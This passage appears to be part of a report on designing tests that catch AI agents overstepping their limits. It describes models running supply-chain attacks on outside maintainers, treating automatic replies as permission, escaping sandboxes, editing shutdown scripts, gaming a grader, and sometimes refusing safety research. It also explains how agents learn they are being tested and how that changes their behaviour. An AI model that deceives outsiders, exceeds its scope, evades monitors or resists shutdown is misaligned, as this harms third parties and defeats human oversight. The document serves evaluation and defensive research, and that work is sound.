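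### Simulating the outside world

AISI's next test of this behavior simulated the internet connection. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models made up the result of every command. The researchers had one model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off the cyber classifiers of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

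Most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier part of a long run when the transcript no longer fits in the model's context window. The message described a series of failed attempts and some ideas to investigate, none of them a supply-chain attack. This let the testers simulate an agent that had been stuck for hours without running one for that long.

To observe a complete attack, the simulation had to provide something for the agent to act on at each stage.

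| Stage | What the simulation had to provide | Effect outside the permitted scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Research the outside project | A public code repository and details of its maintainer | No |
| Develop and test the attack | Plausible results from code that never ran | No |
| Create a fake identity | Email providers, account registration and checks for human users | Yes |
| Influence the reviewer | A maintainer who reads messages and replies | Yes |
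| Deliver the malicious code | A decision by the maintainer to accept or refuse it | Yes |

If the simulated email provider had returned an error, the attack would have stopped at the third stage without showing whether the model was willing to deceive a maintainer. Many runs still ended without showing this, because the model couldn't get past a simulated check or obtain an email address before its turns ran out. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on how often the models would deceive a maintainer in this test.

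GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. They counted an attack as completed if the model tried to deliver malicious code, whether or not the maintainer accepted it.

Astra took unsanctioned actions much less often when its instructions were clearer. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behavior in early testing, it took such actions in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). AISI's prompt in July had no general rule like this. Even with the rule, 8% is a high rate for an action that could damage software used by strangers, so testers can't rely on wording alone.

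Souly and colleagues also found a fault in Inspect's agent software, a standard test tool. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Each time, the software replied with its default message, an instruction to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. A default reply that explicitly grants no new permission would remove this ambiguity and make any later attack easier to interpret.

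The simulation gives testers an unusually complete transcript, because the other models write everything that happens in the simulated world. For the same reason, there is no system trace or network log to compare it with. An exploit works whenever the simulator's output says it does, so the test measures whether a model will attempt an attack but is poor evidence of whether the attack would succeed.

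### Whether a simulated result carries over

Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation of their results. Astra correctly identified some errors in the simulation, including a fault in one of the checks for human users, but also reported errors that didn't exist. To reduce errors in the simulation, the researchers gave the simulating model tools for calculations it often got wrong and let it go back and replace faulty responses.

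Recognizing a test could bias the rate either way. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Souly and colleagues believe the second possibility may explain some of Astra's behavior. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated.

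During the actual incident, Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated, but its package ran on 15 real systems. A model that can mistake the internet for a simulation is a danger to other people even if it attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation.

The same model was worst in both the real and simulated tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published after its incident, is the broadest comparison.

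This 2026 investigation found that most of the models it covered sometimes carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulated challenges, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. Mythos 5 also had the most affected runs on the real internet in July. This match between simulated and real results is encouraging, but the researchers had modeled the simulated scenarios on known incidents, so it is only weak evidence that a simulation can reveal a kind of misbehavior nobody has seen before.

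### Choosing between a closed, an open and a simulated network

| Network | Outward behavior that testers can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Refused attempts to connect | Nobody learns what the agent would have done next |
| Open | Whole attacks, with the reactions of real people and systems | Third parties bear the risk, and haven't agreed to it |
| Simulated | Each stage that the simulator can imitate | The model may recognize the simulation, and the attack never has to work |

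In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The results are strong evidence of ability, but because AISI kept the internet off throughout, they can't show whether either model would have attacked an outside project if it had got stuck, as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulation.

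A closed network, with any necessary tools copied in beforehand, is usually the best choice for measuring ability. A simulation is better for measuring whether an agent would attack outsiders. An open connection is hard to justify for either purpose when the classifiers are off, because the extra realism puts people who don't know about the test at risk. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges.

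### Checking the exits before a run

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, a closed network, let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nothing left the range, but the models started from a better position than AISI had intended.

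Configuration files record what somebody meant to build. To find out what an agent can actually reach, testers have to send traffic. The following check is based on how the 2026 incidents began:

1. **Probe from every machine.** Run the probe in the finished environment, with the agent's own account, from its starting point and from every other machine it could take over. In Anthropic's case, the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed during the task.
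2. **Try to reach an outside server that the testers control.** Use its name and its numeric address, several types of connection, and every proxy or package service available. Check the server's own log, because a message can get out even if no reply comes back.
3. **Repeat the probe from a machine that should have access.** If this fails too, the probe or the server is broken, and silence from the sandbox proves nothing.
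4. **Check the alarm.** The firewall should have logged each refused attempt and alerted someone who can stop the run.
5. **Test the internal boundaries.** Include traffic with a false sender address, which would have exposed the fault in Zero Energy.
6. **Look up every invented name.** Search the public internet for the scenario's companies, web addresses, packages and code projects. A shared name led models to real targets in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular.
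7. **Compare the results with the prompt.** If the prompt says there is no internet access and the probe gets out, the run shouldn't start.

If a test needs some internet access, the same probe should reach the permitted destinations and nothing else. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the permitted targets in advance, tying the agent's credentials and tools to them, and giving the operator a stop rule they can readily use. A written list would also have spared AISI some of the work of deciding afterward which actions were unsanctioned.

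Testers should repeat the check whenever the environment changes and send a harmless probe at intervals during long runs. The check finds routes that are already open, so it would have caught the problem in Irregular's environment. It would probably have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's ExploitGym containers, because the agents there opened a route out themselves.

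## How the design of an environment decides what can be observed

Agents in Irregular's environment attacked real organizations for months before anyone noticed. On a closed network, the same agents couldn't have attacked anyone, and a search of the transcripts would have found nothing. An escalation enters a test's findings only if four conditions hold:

1. An opportunity exists. The environment contains a weakness, an open connection, a stray credential or something else that the agent could use beyond its task.
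2. The agent takes it.
3. A sensor records the attempt.
4. Someone reads the record and attributes the attempt to a particular run.

The expected number of findings is

*N* · *o* · *a* · *s* · *r*

where *N* is the number of runs, *o* is the share of runs with an opportunity, *a* is the chance that an agent with an opportunity takes it, *s* is the chance that a sensor records an attempt, and *r* is the chance that someone reads a recorded attempt and attributes it.

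In an invented example, testers start 1,000 runs, and half contain an opportunity. Agents take 2% of these opportunities, which makes 10 attempts. The sensors record eight of them, and staff read and attribute a quarter of what the sensors record:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2

On average, the testers would report escalation in 0.2% of runs, when the true figure is 1%. They would have about a 14% chance of finding none. Reading every record would raise the expected number of findings from 2 to 8, while a perfect sensor would raise it only to 2.5.

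Reading through runs is slow, though. AISI reviewed all 122 runs after its July incident, and The Record reports that they contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

An average can also hide the attempts that matter most. Suppose eight of the ten attempts are minor and the sensor always records them, while the other two are kernel exploits that switch the sensor off. Then *s* is still 0.8, but the findings will never include a kernel exploit.

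### What zero findings support

If each run has the same chance *p* of an escalation and the testers detect every escalation, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*. If 122 runs showed no escalations, the bound would be 2.4%, so the agent could still escalate about once in 41 runs.

If only a fifth of escalations appear in the findings, as in the invented example (0.8 × 0.25), the bound rises to about 12%. If half the runs also contained no opportunity to escalate, agents could be taking up to 24% of the opportunities they had.

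Testers seldom know what share of misbehaviour they detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the users and wrote the tool outputs. An automated grader flagged some runs for sabotage. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, and the researchers confirmed no sabotage by any model.

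The grader was hard to tune without a confirmed case of sabotage, and checking the runs it flagged can't show the sabotage it missed. One solution would be to hide known examples of sabotage among the transcripts. If the grader and reviewers catch 40 out of 50, they detect about 80% of that kind of sabotage.

Refusals also complicate the count. Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the safety research. An agent that refuses at the start has no chance to sabotage the work, so *n* should include only the runs where the agent had that chance. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. More runs of the same test wouldn't reveal such a model, because it would never be that confident during the test.

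The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. Shared services break this assumption. In OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board. The formula for expected findings still holds if *a* is the average over all runs, but the actual count may be anywhere from zero to several hundred. If the outcome depends on whether one agent finds a flaw and tells the rest, 122 runs on one service are closer to a single trial than to 122 independent trials.

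Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of runs, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs that share a service and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With a modest ρ of 0.1, 1,000 runs in ten groups of 100 count as about 92 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. Testers who put every run on one service can't estimate ρ, because they have only one group.

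### Paired environments

To find out whether a design choice affects escalation, testers can run the same agent in two environments that differ only in that choice. An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so testers need enough runs in each environment to rule out chance. About 20 runs in each will usually reveal a difference between escalation rates of 10% and 50%. Detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4% takes over 1,100 runs in each.

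Souly and colleagues built their sabotage scenarios this way, varying four factors: the aim of the research, the method, whether the research might replace the model doing it, and whether a user was present. They found that refusals depended mainly on the aim.

The researchers also found an unintended difference. They had told the language model running the test to look for misalignment, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks in ways that made them more troubling. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's math into one on teaching a model to solve pupils' homework for them, and the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers removed the instruction to look for misalignment and toned down the task descriptions. They made both changes together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

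The model running the test could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach in a new branch, often after the agent refused or remarked on being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches. For escalation, "any branch" seems the right count because it includes attacks in abandoned branches.

### Six choices and what they reveal

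When a task can't be solved by the intended route, testers can observe what an agent does when it gets stuck. Tests with only solvable tasks mostly miss this behavior. In the ExploitGym runs and AISI's July tests, tasks were blocked by accident. AISI now plans to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Testers can then block tasks on purpose. In the paired escape test suggested earlier, for example, one version of the task needs a file from outside the container. A third version could need the same file but tell the agent that it may stop and report the problem. If the agent no longer escalates in the third version, it probably overstepped because it saw no acceptable way to give up.

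Reachable services determine how far an escalation can go. Decoys let testers observe more than refused connections without putting outsiders at risk. For example, testers could put a login for a fake administration service in a settings file that the agent will probably read. Each run gets a different login, and the fake service keeps its log outside the sandbox. If an agent uses the login, the log immediately identifies the run, which brings both *s* and *r* close to 1.

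A decoy login that goes unused is harder to interpret, because the agent may have respected the limit or may never have seen the login. A paired version of the task that permits using the login would show whether agents can find and use it. The decoy would also miss an agent that copies the login for later or gets around the limit another way.

A decoy has to look real, or the model may suspect a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests in which one version named a plausible website and the other an obviously fictional one. They then collected passages from models' written reasoning. For one model, QwQ-32B, 57% of the passages in which the model suspected a test came from the fictional versions, compared with 39% of the passages in which it didn't. Plausible names help,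 but 43% of the passages showing suspicion still came from requests that used them.

**The token budget** limits how long an agent can explore. In the escape tests, success rose with the budget, and a short budget can end a run before an attack reaches its later stages. Testers can study this effect without separate runs by giving every agent a long budget, recording when each first oversteps, and counting how many did so within a shorter limit. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, because an agent that sees a limit approaching may behave differently. Comparing levels of reasoning effort does require separate runs, because effort changes how the agent thinks before each action.

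**Instructions** determine which actions count as escalation and affect how often agents take them. AISI left a ban on social engineering out of its July prompt because earlier models hadn't seemed to need one. Testers can use a vague scope to see how an agent judges limits for itself, but they need an explicit ban to see whether it obeys one and to record violations that are hard to dispute. A natural comparison is to run the same prompt with and without the ban, similar to AISI's later test of a one-sentence scope rule on GPT-6 Astra.

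Most benchmarks exclude **shared state**, which lets one run influence another. *SeClaw* (2026), which tests agents for security risks, starts a fresh container for every run and destroys it afterward so that nothing left behind affects the next result. This also prevents testers from observing the behavior that made the ExploitGym incident so large. Testers could compare 20 groups of ten agents that share a store with 20 groups in which each agent has its own. They should treat this as 40 results, one per group, rather than 400.

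Sensor placement doesn't affect the agent unless the agent can see the sensor. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by students, takes snapshots of the files before and after each run and grades only what the agent created or changed. That is sensible for grading coursework, but the snapshots would not show that an agent had read a password and sent it elsewhere. Testers can compare hidden sensors by recording the same runs with all of them and counting what each one caught. For a visible sensor, they need to compare runs with the sensor and without it, because the agent may behave better when it knows about the sensor.

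Some transcripts show less than others because some developers give outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares raw reasoning with summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 and reports clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of raw reasoning records but only 2.6% of summaries. Weaker signs appeared in 53% and 29%, respectively. An evaluator who sees only summaries would therefore miss about half of the cases visible in the raw reasoning.

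### What an agent can learn about its test

Evaluation awareness can change *a*, the rate at which agents take opportunities, even if nothing else in the environment changes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists several cues that earlier research identified, including words typical of evaluations, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal tone.

An agent can also learn about its evaluation from the sandbox itself. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the agent's only outside network access was through internal proxies to language models.

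The agent identified AISI from domain names in network settings and security certificates. It used a username in the container's settings to find an employee's full name, and it identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. A single request to the model service returned the names of over 1,000 fine-tuned models, which the agent used to work out an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

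AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same facts in other ways. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to external services, and read AISI's domain name from their certificates. The agent also concluded that it was in a sandbox for evaluations.

AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do this during an ordinary task, but it does show that hiding individual clues is unreliable. AISI adds that removing as much detail as possible may not help either, because an empty environment can also suggest a test. Filling the sandbox with the clutter of a working machine is probably better, and testers could have an agent explore it beforehand to find any remaining signs of a test.

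A realistic environment only partly prevents models from suspecting a test. Souly and colleagues closely imitated the tools of Claude Code and asked models to tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use at AISI. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. This matters less if an agent's real work sometimes includes equally odd tasks, because the agent would be suspicious there too.

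### Measuring evaluation awareness

The easiest method is to count how often a model mentions being tested. In the sabotage scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

A model may become better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when AISI asked the models afterward whether the interaction had been a test, correct identification rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. However, asking afterward may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the run.

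Researchers have therefore looked inside the models for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six open models studied, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses did. The two kinds of prompt also differ in style and subject, so the probe may be detecting those differences rather than a belief about being tested.

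To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods, and none could reliably predict the sign.

Their model is less useful for agent tests. When told outright in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model produced the sign in 99.9% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 6.3% and 0.4% of runs on two agent benchmarks. Testers therefore still have no reliable way to tell whether an agent has recognized a test if it doesn't say so.

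### How awareness changes behavior

Several studies use steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make the model more or less suspicious that it is being tested. Their results are mixed.

| Model | Change | Effect on behavior | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Less aware | Carried out twice as many harmful tasks with realistic details | Abdelnabi and Salem |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less aware | Misaligned behavior increased | *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Anthropic's results |
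| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Less aware | Self-preservation rate nearly unchanged | *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | More aware | Self-preservation rate fell from 56.7% to 39.9% | The same |

Abdelnabi and Salem also found that making models more aware of being tested increased harmful behavior on tasks with obviously fictional details, perhaps because nobody seemed likely to get hurt. Other work that Donnelly and colleagues cite found that adding or removing statements about testing had little or no effect on open models' answers.

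Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness as one thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separated two kinds of suspicion in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such thoughts into its reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. An environment that looks like a capture-the-flag contest could therefore raise the rate of escalation, while one that looks like a safety exam could lower it.

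Testers can't apply a standard correction for this because even the direction of the effect varies. They can run the environment with and without a suspected cue, such as a fictional domain name. If the escalation rates match, that cue probably isn't driving the result, though others might be.

### Do planted opportunities provoke the behavior?

One objection to these tests is that testers create the behavior they are measuring when they plant an opportunity to misbehave, block the honest route and then count how many agents take the opportunity.

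In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models sometimes misbehave because they infer that safety researchers want an interesting result. The models tested judged the interaction to be an evaluation in 15% to 55% of cases, even when told that they were helping real users. Prompts written in a researcher's style raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. A model hiding bad intentions should behave well when it suspects a test, so misbehavior by a model that suspects one seems better explained by a desire to please.

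The argument has gaps. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might not always act on its suspicion. They couldn't separate scheming from sycophancy by analyzing the model's internal activity, so it remains plausible that the model was performing for researchers. The model might also misbehave more when it suspects a test because it thinks nobody can be hurt.

Still, the objection is right that a rate from a planted test is conditional. It estimates how often an agent takes an opportunity of that kind, and testers have to measure separately how often such opportunities arise in ordinary work. If agents take 2% of them and one task in 1,000 contains one, a million tasks would produce about 20 escalations. Reporting only the 2% would make the problem sound far larger. But if testers used only ordinary tasks, they would need about 150,000 runs without an escalation to rule out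 a rate of 20 per million.

Testers can also check whether a test provoked the behavior by keeping the decoy but removing the pressure, or by rewriting a researcher's prompt in the style of an ordinary user. If the behavior disappears, the pressure or the style probably caused it. If it persists, the objection that the test provoked it is much weaker.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that testers don't need to plant weaknesses to observe agents using them. Agents used flaws in OpenAI's package service and an open connection in Irregular's environment, though nobody had intended to provide either. These cases can't show how often agents use such opportunities, because nobody knows how many similar ones they passed up.

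### The cases side by side

In the table, delay means the time between an agent's action and the point when the testers learned that their agent was responsible.

| Case | Opportunity | Sensor that fired | Delay | What the sensor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | Weakness planted in the container | Scorer that checks the flag | None | Unplanned routes; damage during successful escapes |
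| ROME training | Outbound access and processors reserved for training | Cloud provider's firewall | Not published | Which agent caused the traffic, and why |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Shutdown script that the agent could edit | Marker file | None; checked after each run | Failed attempts to interfere |
| OpenAI's post with the wrong time | Browser that ran as root | Later review of the model's reasoning | Not published, but after the reward | Nothing reported; the grader had passed the run |
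| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Package service with internet access and a shared store | Hugging Face's security telemetry | Nine days from the start of the attack | The message board and the hundreds of separate agents |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | None during the runs; a later transcript search | Up to about seven months | The January incident, in the first search |
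| AISI's cyber ranges | Internet access allowed on purpose | General security monitoring, which flagged Tor traffic | Up to three days | Earlier activity that didn't look unusual |
| AISI's OpenClaw experiment | Identifying details left in the sandbox | The agent's own answers | None; AISI had asked | How often an agent would look unprompted |
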